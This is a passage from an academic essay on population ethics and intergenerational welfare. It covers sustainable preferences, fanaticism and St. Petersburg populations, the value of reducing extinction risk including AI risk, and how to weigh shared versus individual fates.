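Chichilnisky (2010), in *Sustainable development*, describes rankings that avoid both. She calls a ranking a sustainable preference if it is complete, improves whenever any generation becomes better off, and is neither kind of dictatorship. With a finite number of generations, we could give each generation less weight than the one before and then add some extra weight to the last. Her version for an infinite future adds a discounted sum to a measure of the long run. The mixed objective that Chichilnisky and colleagues offer is an example:

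W = (1 − w)[β(1)U(1) + β(2)U(2) + …] + w[aL + (1 − a)M]

where β(t) is the discount factor for generation t, and w is between 0 and 1. L and M are the lowest and highest levels that people's utilities keep coming close to, however far ahead we look. If utility settles down to a single level, L and M are both equal to it. If it keeps fluctuating, a determines how pessimistic the evaluation is.

Chichilnisky also proves that every sustainable preference has two parts of this general kind if it is continuous and the trade-off between two generations does not depend on how well off they are. Her example is a forest that will eventually die unless early generations preserve enough trees. Suppose conservation gives 50 generations a utility of 0.9 and everyone after them 1, while neglect gives 1,000 generations a utility of 1 and everyone after them 0. With a discount factor of 0.99 and weights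 that add up to 1, conservation has a value of 0.9605 and neglect 0.99996, so discounting alone favours neglect. Conservation is better if the long run has a weight of more than about 3.8%.

However, there may be no best policy. Suppose a community can fish a lake heavily, with a utility of 0.7 a year, or stop fishing for ten years, with a utility of 0, and then have 0.9 a year forever. At a discount rate of 5%, waiting another year to stop always raises the discounted sum and leaves the long-run level at 0.9, so every stopping date is worse than a later one. But never stopping is worse than stopping late enough, because it lowers the long-run level to 0.7.

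Chichilnisky shows that for a standard problem about a renewable resource, a best policy exists only if the discount rate approaches zero. Weights proportional to 1/t² meet this condition and have a finite sum. The weights from the uncertain hazard also meet it, but their sum is infinite. She cites tentative evidence that people use lower discount rates for more distant projects, about 10% a year for ten years and 2% for a century. How people choose does not establish what they owe to later generations.

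### The weight as a chance of lasting forever

If w is the probability that extinction never happens, as Chichilnisky and colleagues suggest, then β(t) is the probability that generation t exists, given that extinction eventually happens. On this reading, W is an expected value over histories with and without extinction.

But the two parts are in different units. Suppose there is one person in each generation, everyone has a utility of 0.8, and the expected number of generations is about 1,000 if humanity eventually dies out. The first part of the formula is then a total of about 800, while the second is the utility of a single life, 0.8. Taken literally, this makes endless survival far worse than eventual extinction. We could divide the first part by the expected population, so that both parts are 0.8, but then lasting forever would be no better than dying out. So we can't use the probability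 of lasting forever to set the weight until we decide how to compare a finite total with an endless one.

### Sustainable preferences in a climate model

Using the formula also requires choosing a weight. *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship* (Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky, 2017) tests a range of weights in the 2008 version of DICE, Nordhaus's economic model of climate change. Because the model's last period is the year 2200, the paper uses undiscounted utility in that year in place of the long-run level. The table shows the best policies under different objectives, with Nordhaus's discount rate for the discounted sums.

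| Objective | Highest warming in the reported years | Emissions cut in 2015 | Emissions cut in 2105 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum only | 3.47°C | 16% | 44% |
| Undiscounted sum | 2.58°C | 25% | 67% |
| Mixed, weight of 10⁻⁹ on the discounted sum | 3.30°C | 18% | 46% |
| Mixed, weight of 10⁻¹⁰ on the discounted sum | 2.75°C | 5% | 100% |
| Mixed, weight of 10⁻¹¹ on the discounted sum | 1.04°C | 100% | 100% |

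Giving the final period a weight of 1/60, an equal share among the model's 60 periods, left the best policy the same as under ordinary discounting. The policy changed only when the discounted sum had almost no weight, and then it changed abruptly. When that weight was 10⁻¹⁰, the best policy was to cut emissions less at first than under ordinary discounting and then eliminate them around 2100. This favours the earliest people and those alive in 2200 at the expense of everyone in between.

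Lowering the discount rate could even allow more warming. At a weight of 10⁻¹¹, reducing pure time preference from 1.5% to 0.1% raised peak warming from 1.04°C to 2.00°C. The lower rate made the discounted sum larger relative to utility in 2200.

Botzen and colleagues note that what counts as a small weight depends on how the model measures utility. If we nevertheless read the weight on the final period as the chance that humanity lasts forever, that chance would have to be about 99.9999999% to affect climate policy noticeably. Chichilnisky has also suggested basing the weight on how valuable a resource is when it is about to run out. This could justify an extreme weight but does not provide a number.

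The exact figures may not be reliable. With a weight of 10⁻¹¹ on the discounted sum, world output in 2195 was less than half its level under ordinary discounting, which is surprising because the objective then depends almost entirely on people alive in 2200. The model also leaves out extinction, and its population grows the same way under every policy, so the test shows how the formula treats a distant generation that is certain to exist.

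### Bounded lives and unbounded numbers

Limiting how good or bad each life can be does not limit the total utility of a population. Suppose humanity will have 2 members with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and in general 2ᵏ members with probability 2⁻ᵏ for each positive integer k. Each possibility adds 2ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ = 1 to the expected population, and there are infinitely many possibilities. The expected population is therefore infinite, even though the actual population is certain to be finite and each life has bounded utility.

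This is the St. Petersburg paradox with people in place of prizes. Ord describes why such a gamble is hard to value. If its value is infinite, it is worth more than any result it could have, so whoever chooses it is certain to be disappointed. But any finite value is too low. If we stop the list at k = 1,000 and assume that nobody exists otherwise, the expected population is 1,000, and stopping later raises it without limit.

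It also creates a conflict between judging policies by people's prospects and judging them by outcomes. Suppose the possible people are divided into groups, with 2 in group 1, 4 in group 2, 8 in group 3 and so on, and a number k is drawn with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Everyone who lives will have an equally good life. Under policy A, all of group k lives. Under policy B, a coin toss decides which half of group k + 1 lives, and a second coin toss decides which one of the two people in group 1 also lives.

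Under policy A, someone in group 3 lives if k is 3, which has a probability of 1/8. Under policy B, they live if k is 2 and the coin toss favours their half, which also has a probability of 1/8. The two policies' probabilities are equal for every other group too, so every possible person has the same prospects under both. But whatever k is, A results in 2ᵏ people and B in 2ᵏ + 1, so B always has one more good life.

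Zachary Goodsell used a St. Petersburg case to make this kind of argument in *A St Petersburg Paradox for Risky Welfare Aggregation* (2021). He concluded that other central principles about value conflict with the principle that prospects are equally good if they are the same for every possible person. In the example, someone who accepts that principle has to deny that B is better, even though B adds a good life in every case. The example would not work with a finite expected population, because people's chances of living would then add up to the same expected number under both policies. Requiring a finite expected population therefore also protects the link between what is good for each person and what is good overall.

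### A chain of small risks

Large enough finite populations cause a similar problem. Beckstead and Thomas (2024), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange makes the possible gain ten times larger and the chance of getting it only 0.1% smaller. After 50,000 exchanges, the possible gain is 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, but the chance of getting it is less than one in 10²¹, so the ticket's owner will almost certainly die that night.

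If every exchange is an improvement, and an improvement on an improvement is better than what one started with, the last ticket is better than the first. This leaves three possibilities:

- A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for an arbitrarily small chance of something sufficiently enormous.
- A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
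- A non-transitive theory allows one prospect to be better than a second and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third.

In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson (2023) adapts the argument to choices between the present and the future. Suppose it is better to give a very large number of future people great lives than to give present people a smaller benefit. Suppose also that we can slightly reduce the chance of success and still have an improvement, if we make the future lives sufficiently better. Repeating this step eventually leaves only a one-in-a-thousand chance of improving the future. If every step is an improvement and betterness is transitive, this small chance is better than a guaranteed benefit to people today.

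Wilkinson also argues from the ex ante Pareto principle. Suppose the same future people will exist whatever we do. They can all have either great lives for certain or a one-in-a-thousand chance of fantastic lives, with okay lives otherwise. If a fantastic life is more than 1,000 times as far above an okay life as a great one is, the gamble gives each person a higher expected utility and so is better for everyone it affects.

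The limit on each life's utility can block this second argument. If an okay life has a utility of 0.5 and a great one 0.6, the argument needs a fantastic life to have a utility of more than 100.5, but the maximum is 1. The equal-chance objective can therefore be timid about how good lives are, but it is reckless about how many there are if non-existence is worth 0 and numbers have no limit. For example, 10 billion people at 0.6 for certain gives an expected total of 6 billion, while a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²³ people at 0.6, and nobody otherwise, gives 60 billion. The objective therefore ranks the gamble higher, even though it almost certainly leads to extinction.

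### The costs of avoiding recklessness

Giving up transitivity lets someone accept every exchange and still prefer the first ticket to the last. It doesn't settle which ticket they should choose, because for each one there is another they consider better. It also means giving up expected utility theory, which the equal-chance objective depends on.

The obvious way to be timid is to cap the total value of a population. Suppose a history with N billion good lives has value N/(N + 100), which never reaches 1. Society can either add 10 billion good lives for certain or take a one-in-ten chance of adding 150 billion.

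| Good lives that the choice does not affect | Gain in value from the certain addition | Expected gain in value from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.091 | 0.060 |
| 900 billion | 0.00099 | 0.00130 |

The certain addition is better if nobody else ever lives, but the gamble is better if there are 900 billion other good lives, even if those lives were in the distant past or are on a planet nobody here will ever reach. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) discusses an argument from Beckstead and Thomas about this kind of dependence on remote places and times. He uses "Fanaticism" for the view that for any good outcome, there is a tiny chance of an enormous good that is even better, along with a similar claim about disasters.

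A value of 1 − exp(−N/100) would avoid the dependence, since other people's lives would scale both gains down by the same factor. But if N can be negative, as when misery exceeds happiness, this formula has no lower bound, so tiny chances of vast suffering can still dominate. Only straight lines and exponential curves avoid the dependence, and neither is bounded both above and below.

Ord observes that bounding total value also changes how we compare ordinary, finite populations, because an additional happy life becomes worth less the more people there are. Someone could accept this to avoid the repugnant conclusion or the gamble on 10²³ people, but they would also have to accept that a disaster killing a billion people matters less in a larger population.

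In another of Wilkinson's arguments, people don't know how good life was in the ancient Indus Valley. Some ways of rejecting Fanaticism would lead them to make a choice that they know they would reverse whatever they learned about those lives, even though the choice doesn't affect those lives. It seems better to choose now what one is certain to prefer after learning more. Russell argues that this principle, in its general form, conflicts with Fanaticism as well. For example, suppose we compare two independent St. Petersburg populations by their expected totals. If we learned the size of the first, it would be finite, so we would prefer the second, whose expected size would still be infinite. If we learned the size of the second instead, we would prefer the first for the same reason. The principle therefore implies that each population is better than the other.

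Another option is to ignore very small probabilities, for example anything below one in a million. An extinction risk of one in two million a year would be ignored, but the same risk adds up to about one in 20,000 over a century, which is above the threshold. The decision therefore depends on whether we assess the risk by the year or by the century. If people ignored the risk every year for two million years, humanity would have a 63% chance of dying out. The rule would also permit refusing a free precaution against a one-in-two-million disaster, unless we added a separate rule for breaking ties.

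In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, Schwitzgebel (2024) rejects the demand for a theory that covers all these cases. He regards formal decision theory as a tool that people can put aside when it leads to bad results, as they have done for most of history. This is reasonable advice for someone on their deathbed with a ticket, but it is harder for a defender of the equal-chance objective to accept. Expected utility theory is their reason for adding up utilities, so they would need to say how large a population has to be before that reason fails.

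Ord's best guess is that we should keep the reckless ranking and limit what we are morally required to do. On his view, a small gain for every future generation could be better than a large gain for our own, and choosing it would be praiseworthy, but we might sometimes be allowed to choose the gain for ourselves. This protects people from having to make unlimited sacrifices for tiny chances of enormous populations, but it does not explain why those chances should rank so highly.

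## The value of preventing extinction

The extinction-adjusted original position takes the risk of extinction as given. But some government decisions change this risk, such as funding pandemic defences or developing new weapons. To evaluate such decisions, we have to separate background risk, which no available policy can change, from avoidable risk, which the decision changes.

### Empty generations

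Chichilnisky and colleagues base their weights on "unavoidable background extinction hazards" and leave out new hazards created by "foolish policy". However, when they discuss generations whose size depends on policy, they include policies that raise the risk of extinction. An avoidable extinction then counts as a series of later generations with nobody in them, and everyone who could have been born contributes 0, the value of non-existence.

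As before, s(t) is the probability of surviving background risks until date t. Let a(t) be the probability, under a particular policy, that no avoidable disaster has ended humanity by then. If the two kinds of risk are independent and U(t) is the expected total utility of generation t if it exists, the policy's value is

W = s(1)a(1)U(1) + s(2)a(2)U(2) + …

The two probabilities multiply U(t) in the same way, but it matters which risks each one includes, because s(t) also determines the chooser's chances of being each possible person. If those chances changed with the policy, the chooser would be judging each policy from a different original position.

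Whether a risk counts as background depends on the options being considered, not on its physical cause. The risk of an asteroid impact is background when a government is deciding on pensions, but partly avoidable when it is deciding whether to pay for telescopes.

### What one percentage point is worth

Suppose 8 billion people are alive, each with a lifetime utility of 6 on a scale where a neutral life has 0. If humanity survives, 80 billion people will live later, with a utility of 7 each. A policy would cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%. For simplicity, assume that extinction would happen after the present people have lived out their lives, and that there is no background risk. We can compare the rules by asking how much utility each present person could give up before the policy stopped being worthwhile.

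For a total utilitarian, the policy adds 0.01 × 80 billion × 7 = 5.6 billion units of expected utility. This justifies a loss of up to 0.7 units for each of 8 billion people. With a critical level of 5, each later life adds only 2 units, so the limit falls to 0.2 units per person.

Average utility is 6 if humanity dies out and (8 × 6 + 80 × 7)/88, or about 6.91, if it survives, so the policy raises expected average utility by about 0.0091. If each present person loses x, the average falls by x if humanity dies out, but only by x/11 if it survives, because present people are then one-eleventh of the total. The expected loss is 0.19x + 0.81x/11, or about 0.264x, so the limit on x is about 0.034.

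| | Later people at 7 | Later people at 5 | Later people at 5, with 100 billion past people at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Critical level of 5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Expected average | 0.034 | Survival counts as a loss | 0.16 |

If later people would have a utility of 5, a total utilitarian would still accept a loss of 0.5 per person. With a critical level of 5, lives at 5 add no value, so no sacrifice is worthwhile. Average utility would be about 5.09 if humanity survives and 6 if it dies out, so someone who maximises expected average utility would reject the policy even if it required no sacrifice.

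This depends partly on the assumption that extinction does not harm anyone alive. If extinction killed present people early, lowering their utility from 6 to 4, the average would be higher with survival, and each present person could give up about 0.04 to reduce the risk. But later people would then matter mainly because they would raise an average that the disaster had lowered.

The example also shows what goes wrong if avoidable risk is part of the weights. Suppose later people would have a utility of 7 and the extinction risk is 20%. If later people get a weight of 0.8 with or without the policy, the policy seems to have no benefit, because their utility if they exist is the same either way. We could instead use weights of 0.8 without the policy and 0.81 with it, and divide by the expected population in each case so that the chances of being each person add up to 1. This gives 496/72,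 or about 6.889, without the policy and 501.6/72.8, or about 6.890, with it. The most each present person could give up for the policy is then only 0.011. If we keep a fixed list of 88 billion possible people and put extinction in the outcomes, the limit is 0.7 again.

The weights should include background risk, which lowers the gain in the usual way. If there were also a 10% chance that a supervolcano would prevent the later people from existing whatever we did, a total utilitarian would accept a loss of 0.63 per person.

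### People who have already died

The last column of the table adds 100 billion past people with a utility of 3 each. This makes no difference to a total or critical-level utilitarian, because past people contribute the same amount under both policies. But the overall average is now about 3.22 if humanity dies out and 3.98 if it survives and later people have a utility of 5. Someone who maximises the expected average should therefore support the policy and accept a loss of up to 0.16 per present person to get it, even though adding the past people changes nothing for anyone who is alive now or will live later.

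Under average utilitarianism, humanity's survival is good only if past people's utility is below 4.92. If historians discovered that life in the past was better than that, average utilitarians would have to conclude that humanity's survival was bad. Parfit's objection about Egyptology concerned the decision to have a child, but it also applies to pandemic defences.

An average utilitarian could accept this. A chooser who might be anyone who ever lives could turn out to be a medieval peasant, so the quality of peasants' lives affects the chooser's prospects. Adding billions of better lives lowers the chance of being a peasant, but no peasant benefits. The chooser's prospects improve only because other people come into existence, which is not an obvious reason to ask anyone alive to make a sacrifice.

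Average utilitarians could also leave the dead out of the average. In the example, survival at 5 would then count as a loss again. People would also abandon their plans, as they did earlier when the first generation was left out.

A more attractive reply is to average welfare within each generation and then add up the averages. Past people then no longer affect the choice, and an additional generation is good as long as its members have good lives on average. But the value of survival now depends on how people are divided between generations. If the 80 billion later people, each with welfare 7, all live in one generation, each present person should give up at most 0.07 units of welfare for the policy. If they live in ten generations of 8 billion, the limit is 0.7. A person in a large generation also counts for less than a person in a small one, so the chooser no longer has an equal chance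 of being each person.

### How background risk limits the gain

The number of later people in the example was fixed. Over an open-ended future, it depends on the background hazard. Suppose each period of human existence has a value of v and the hazard is always h. A policy that cuts this period's risk by d adds d to the probability that humanity gets through the period. Getting through it secures v for the period itself, (1 − h)v in expectation for the next period, (1 − h)²v for the one after that, and so on. These add up to v/h, so the policy is worth about

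d × v/h = dv/h.

Removing one percentage point of extinction risk is worth about ten years of human life at its present scale if the hazard is 0.1% a year, and about 100 years if it is 0.01%. If v grows by g per period, the gain is roughly dv/(h − g), and it becomes infinite if g is at least as large as h.

Pure time preference reduces the gain in the same way as a higher hazard does. At a hazard of 0.1% a year, removing one percentage point of risk is worth ten years without time preference and about seven months at Nordhaus's rate of 1.5% a year.

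### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that people who recognise a risk of extinction have less reason to prevent it. In their model, humanity dies out in each period with probability M, and if it survives, each person dies with probability m. People who care only about their own consumption discount future consumption for both risks, because either kind of death would prevent them from enjoying it.

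The head of a dynasty also counts the utility of descendants. If births exactly replace deaths, someone in the family will be there to consume as long as humanity survives, so only M matters for the discount rate. Having children insures families against individual deaths but not against extinction. A planner who adds up everyone's lifetime utility reaches the same discount rate in the long run. The table shows annual discount rates for a constant population with an individual death rate of 1.2% a year.

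| | M = 0.1% | M = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish individual | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Dynasty | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Planner, in the long run | 0.1% | 1.0% |

A higher M makes everyone more impatient. Growiec and Prettner infer that a higher M also makes investments in preventing extinction less attractive, and they suggest this helps explain why humanity spends too little on reducing risks from climate change, pandemics and AI.

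But nobody in the model can choose to lower M. The model treats all extinction risk as background risk, whereas an investment in prevention aims to remove some of that risk. The next table uses dv/h and similar calculations to compare an ordinary investment with several kinds of prevention, from a planner's point of view. The gains from prevention are measured in years of human life at its present scale.

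| | M = 0.1% a year | M = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Present value of £100 in 50 years, discounted only for extinction | £95 | £61 |
| Removing 0.05 percentage points of risk from one year | 0.5 years | 0.05 years |
| Halving the risk in one year | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Halving the risk in every year | 1,000 years | 100 years |

The ordinary investment loses value when M is higher. So do two of the three kinds of prevention, because the remaining risk makes it less likely that anyone will enjoy the benefit for long. Halving the risk in a single year has the same value whether M is high or low, because a higher M increases the amount of risk removed but shortens the expected future being protected, and these effects cancel out.

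Recognising a temporary danger makes preventing it more attractive. With a background hazard of 0.1% a year, eliminating a one-off danger of 1% is worth about 10 years of human life, and eliminating one of 10% is worth about 100 years. The paradox therefore applies to long-term investments in general, but to prevention only when a high risk would remain afterwards.

Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. People who believe an intervention would reduce the risk could approve it and lower their estimate of M at the same time. But anyone who pays to prevent extinction presumably believes this, so the exception covers most of the cases the paradox was supposed to explain. Fear of extinction may still make people more impatient in general, and so less willing to pay for prevention, but the model does not test this psychological claim.

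### Whether high risk weakens the case for prevention

Many people who want to prioritize prevention also think the risk is high. Toby Ord, for example, estimated in 2020 that the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was one in six. Existential catastrophes include extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Thorstad (2022) argued in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that high estimates of the risk tend to weaken the case for prevention.

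His later version, *High risk, low reward*, starts with a model in which every century has the same value v and the same risk r, and every catastrophe is an extinction. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth fv, whatever r is. Halving a risk of 20% is worth the same as halving a risk of 2%, and eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of human life. By contrast, removing a fixed number of percentage points from this century's risk is worth a hundred times more when r is 0.2% than when it is 20%.

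Changing the assumptions does not help pessimists much. If the value of a century grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 present centuries when the risk is 20%, and about 5 million when it is 0.02%. If every century has the same value, even an action that cut the risk in every future century by a tenth would be worth only five ninths of a century at a risk of 20%.

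The main exception is what Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis, which holds that humanity is in danger now but will be much safer once it has got through the next few centuries. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century until the danger ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
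|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 centuries | 0.1 centuries |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 centuries | 0.1 centuries |

The period of danger has to be short, because otherwise humanity will probably die out whatever we do this century. The risk afterwards also has to be very low, so that there is a long future to protect.

Thorstad doubts that either condition will hold. Some people expect humanity to become wiser or more united, but several countries already have at least 5% of the world's population, so uniting the world would multiply the number of people their governments care about by at most 20. The argument needs risk to fall by a far larger factor.

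*High risk, low reward* takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, as societies get richer, further consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. The paper raises several objections. The model treats consumption as the cause of the risk, but pessimists mostly worry about new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for deflecting asteroids away from Earth could be used to direct one towards it. And the model assumes that society spends its resources in the best way, although each country would rather leave the cost of global safety to others.

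These are good reasons not to count on a sharp fall in risk, but a small chance of one is enough to change the result. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk will stay at 20% a century forever, and a 10% chance that it will fall to 0.01% after two centuries. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 160, or about 16 centuries. Almost all of this comes from the less likely case. A pessimist must therefore be very confident that the risk will stay high before concluding that prevention has only modest value.

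A different mistake can make prevention look too valuable. According to a forum *Summary* of another of Thorstad's papers, *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, some calculations assume that we can slightly reduce the total risk over a very long time, but overlook how far the risk in each century would have to fall. If the risk is 20% a century, humanity has almost no chance of surviving for 100 centuries. Raising that chance to one in a million would mean lowering the risk to about 13% in every century.

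### The case for giving priority to the far future

Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, argue that our most important decisions matter more for their effects on the far future than for their effects on the next century or so. Their benchmark for doing good in the near term is distributing mosquito nets, which saves a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with three ways of protecting the future, using a main estimate of how many people will live and two much lower ones. The table shows the value of spending $100, in lives.

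| | 10²⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ future people | 10¹⁴ future people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further searches for large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Protection against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Work on the safety of advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

The estimates for AI are the least certain. Greaves and MacAskill assume that there is at least a 0.1% chance this century of an AI catastrophe as bad as extinction, and that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard evidence supports these figures. The asteroid figures have a firmer basis, but at the lowest estimate of the future population, asteroid searches do much less good than mosquito nets.

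They chose the two lower estimates so that the argument would not rest entirely on tiny chances of vast populations. If there were even a 0.01% chance that humanity would settle the galaxy and fill it to capacity, the expected number of future people would be at least 10³².

Their disagreement with Thorstad is mostly about the risk in later centuries. The estimate of 10¹⁴ people corresponds to 10,000 centuries with 10 billion people in each. If the risk is 20% in every century, v/r is five centuries, or 50 billion people. The same spending on AI safety would then be worth 0.05 lives per $100, only twice as much as mosquito nets.

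However, if the risk is 20%, there is also more of it to remove. If all of it came from AI, and $1 billion could still prevent 1% of the catastrophes, the spending would be worth 1% of a century, or 100 million lives. That is 10 lives per $100, 400 times as many as mosquito nets save. With a risk this high, prevention can't bring astronomical gains, but it can still be a better use of money than the alternatives if it is cheap enough.

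Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the case for preventing extinction depends on how one values additional lives and on a pure time preference close to zero. They therefore also discuss scenarios where humanity's descendants survive in huge numbers under a permanent dictatorship or an AI with bad goals. Improving those lives would be good under all three rules in the earlier example, because the value of doing so does not depend on whether adding people is good.

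### Survival at the cost of a worse future

Some ways of reducing the risk of extinction could make the future worse for those who live in it. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0% but permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. If the future is worth 100 with neither extinction nor this government, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it. The paper uses the example to argue against treating the prevention of existential catastrophe as the only priority.

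If P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe and K is the value of the future when we do avoid it, an action that changes them from P₀ and K₀ to P₁ and K₁ has an effect of

(P₁ − P₀)K₀ + P₁(K₁ − K₀).

The world government gains 0.01 × 100 = 1 from survival and loses 1 × 5 = 5 in quality.

In the example of 80 billion later people with a welfare of 7, cutting the risk from 20% to 19% would justify a loss to each later person of about 0.086 for a total utilitarian, 0.025 for someone who uses a critical level of 5, and 0.012 for someone who maximises the expected average. The critical level makes survival less valuable but does not change the importance of how well people live. Someone with a high critical level therefore has more reason to worry about lasting bad institutions and less reason to worry about extinction.

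### Trading survival for growth

People might also accept a risk of extinction to make life better. Suppose that all later people will have a utility of 0.9 unless society adopts a new technology, which will either end humanity or improve their lives. If the highest possible utility is 1 and the number of later people would be the same with or without the technology, provided humanity survives, the technology is worth at most 1 − p, where p is the risk of extinction. This is less than 0.9 if p is above 10%, so no improvement in living standards could then justify the risk. If later people would have a utility of only 0.5 without the technology, the limit would be 50%.

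These limits apply to a total utilitarian. With a critical level of 0.5, the best possible technology raises the value of a life from 0.4 to 0.5, so it is worth an extinction risk of up to 20%. Someone who maximises expected average welfare might accept any risk short of certainty. If present people also have a welfare of 0.9, and we ignore past people and assume that extinction would not harm anyone alive, the average is 0.9 if humanity dies out and higher if the technology works.

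How far growth can raise utility depends on e, the elasticity of marginal utility. The next table compares two cases that both start at a utility of 0.9. In the bounded case, e is 2, so each doubling of consumption halves the distance to the ceiling of 1. In the unbounded case, e is 1, and each doubling adds 0.1.

| Doublings of consumption | Utility, bounded | Highest acceptable risk | Utility, unbounded | Highest acceptable risk |
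|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 5.3% | 1.0 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 9.98% | 1.8 | 50% |
| 81 | almost 1 | 10% | 9.0 | 90% |

The Stern Review sets e at 1, which implies unbounded utility if it applies at every level of income. The extinction-adjusted original position assumes bounded utility, so anyone who uses an e of 1 there has to hold that e eventually rises above 1 as people get richer.

Economists have recently studied this trade-off for transformative AI, meaning AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) expect that it could raise economic growth towards 20% to 30% a year, the rate at which computing power has historically grown. Even 81 doublings of consumption would then take only two to three centuries. Growiec and Prettner compare a scenario in which a benevolent AI brings abundance with others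 in which AI leads to human extinction, either immediately or later.

With a realistic degree of risk aversion, they find that a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction. If the planner could not eliminate the risk, it might prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. This result can reverse only if the utility of consumption has no upper limit, because the gains from abundance can then outweigh the loss of the future, a point they credit to work by the economist Charles Jones. Even then, the planner would pay a lot to make the technology safer, because humanity would lose more by dying out if its future were richer.

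The 10% limit applies only if the technology affects how well people live and not how many people live. Greaves and MacAskill cite estimates that the Earth could support 10 billion people per century without digital minds and 100 trillion with them. If digital minds had equally good lives and counted equally, a total utilitarian would accept a 99.99% risk of extinction to create a civilisation of that size.

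This conflicts with a common-sense judgement in *Beyond Existential Risk* about a guaranteed future in which 100 billion people live at any time, all of them free and wonderfully happy. According to that judgement, it would not be worth giving up the guarantee and accepting a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for the chance of a better future, however good. Bounding each person's utility does not secure this result if the population can grow. Bounding the total value of the population could secure it, but has the drawbacks described earlier.

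## Aversion to risk and to everyone dying together

In the calculations so far, a 1% chance that everybody alive dies at once counts the same as the certain death of one person in a hundred. A total utilitarian considers extinction worse because it also prevents later people from existing, but not because everyone dies together. Many people think dying together should matter, though they disagree about whether sharing a risk makes it better or worse.

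### Three ways to share a chance

Suppose a good life has a utility of 1 and a poor one has a utility of 0 in the three arrangements for Ana and Ben from the derivation of the veil.

| | Ana, heads | Ben, heads | Ana, tails | Ben, tails | Equal-chance value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Opposite fates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| No coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

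In every row, the chooser in the original position has an even chance of a good life, so they are indifferent between the three arrangements.

Gustafsson and colleagues trace the comparison of shared and opposite fates to a 1981 paper by Roger Myerson. Their axioms together lead to the expected sum of φ(u), which is φ(1) + φ(0) in both cases, so giving priority to the worse off in this way does not make the rule sensitive to whether people share a risk. The axiom about people who are certain to exist does not settle the comparison by itself, because no single rearrangement of heads and tails turns one row into the other for both people.

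### Whether a coin toss is fairer

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's paper of almost the same name, Diamond (1967) objected to treating opposite fates and no coin as equally good. He preferred opposite fates because only it gives Ben a chance of the good life. Harsanyi's theorem excludes this preference because it applies the independence condition to society. If a good life for Ana is exactly as good as a good life for Ben, then a lottery between the two must be exactly as good as either. Diamond accepted this kind of reasoning for an individual, who may care only about final results, but thought that society could also care about how it reaches them.

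One way to give weight to Ben's chance is to take the square root of each person's expected utility and add the results. Opposite fates is then worth √0.5 + √0.5, or about 1.41, compared with 1 for no coin. This respects the ex ante Pareto principle, since improving anyone's prospects raises the sum. But suppose holding the lottery uses up resources, leaving the winner with a utility of only 0.9. The lottery is still worth about 1.34, so the rule ranks it above no coin, even though it is certain to end with utilities of 0.9 and 0 instead of 1 and 0.

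There is also a problem after the toss. Once the coin has landed on heads, Ana is certain to have the good life and Ben has no chance of it, which seems to be a reason to toss again. Diamond's supporters can answer that Ben has already had his chance, but then society has to take account of chances that people had in the past and lost.

In his 1975 reply, Harsanyi doubted that a lottery has moral value of its own, as opposed to practical uses such as preventing favouritism. Even if it did, he thought we could regard everyone as having already taken part in a fair lottery over which person to be, so a second one would add nothing. This argument fits the original position, where a chance of being Ana and a chance of the coin favouring you are interchangeable. It is less persuasive as an answer to Ben, who never had an actual chance of being Ana.

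Defenders of the equal-chance objective can also count being passed over without a chance as part of the description of Ben's life. If that lowers Ben's utility from 0 to −0.1, the "no coin" option is worth 0.45 and "opposite fates" is better. This reply keeps the formula, but the value of Ben's life then depends partly on what might have happened to him.

### Equality against catastrophe

Diamond's objection concerns prospects, but we have to look at the final distributions to distinguish a shared fate from opposite fates. Two natural ways of doing this lead to opposite rankings.

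The economist Marc Fleurbaey starts with a person's aversion to inequality. Fleurbaey (2010), in *Assessing risky social situations*, evaluates each outcome by its equally distributed equivalent, which is the utility that would make an equal distribution exactly as good as the actual one. The value of a policy is the expected value of this number. We can measure aversion to inequality with square roots by averaging the square roots of people's utilities and then squaring the result:

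equally distributed equivalent = [(√u₁ + √u₂) / 2]²

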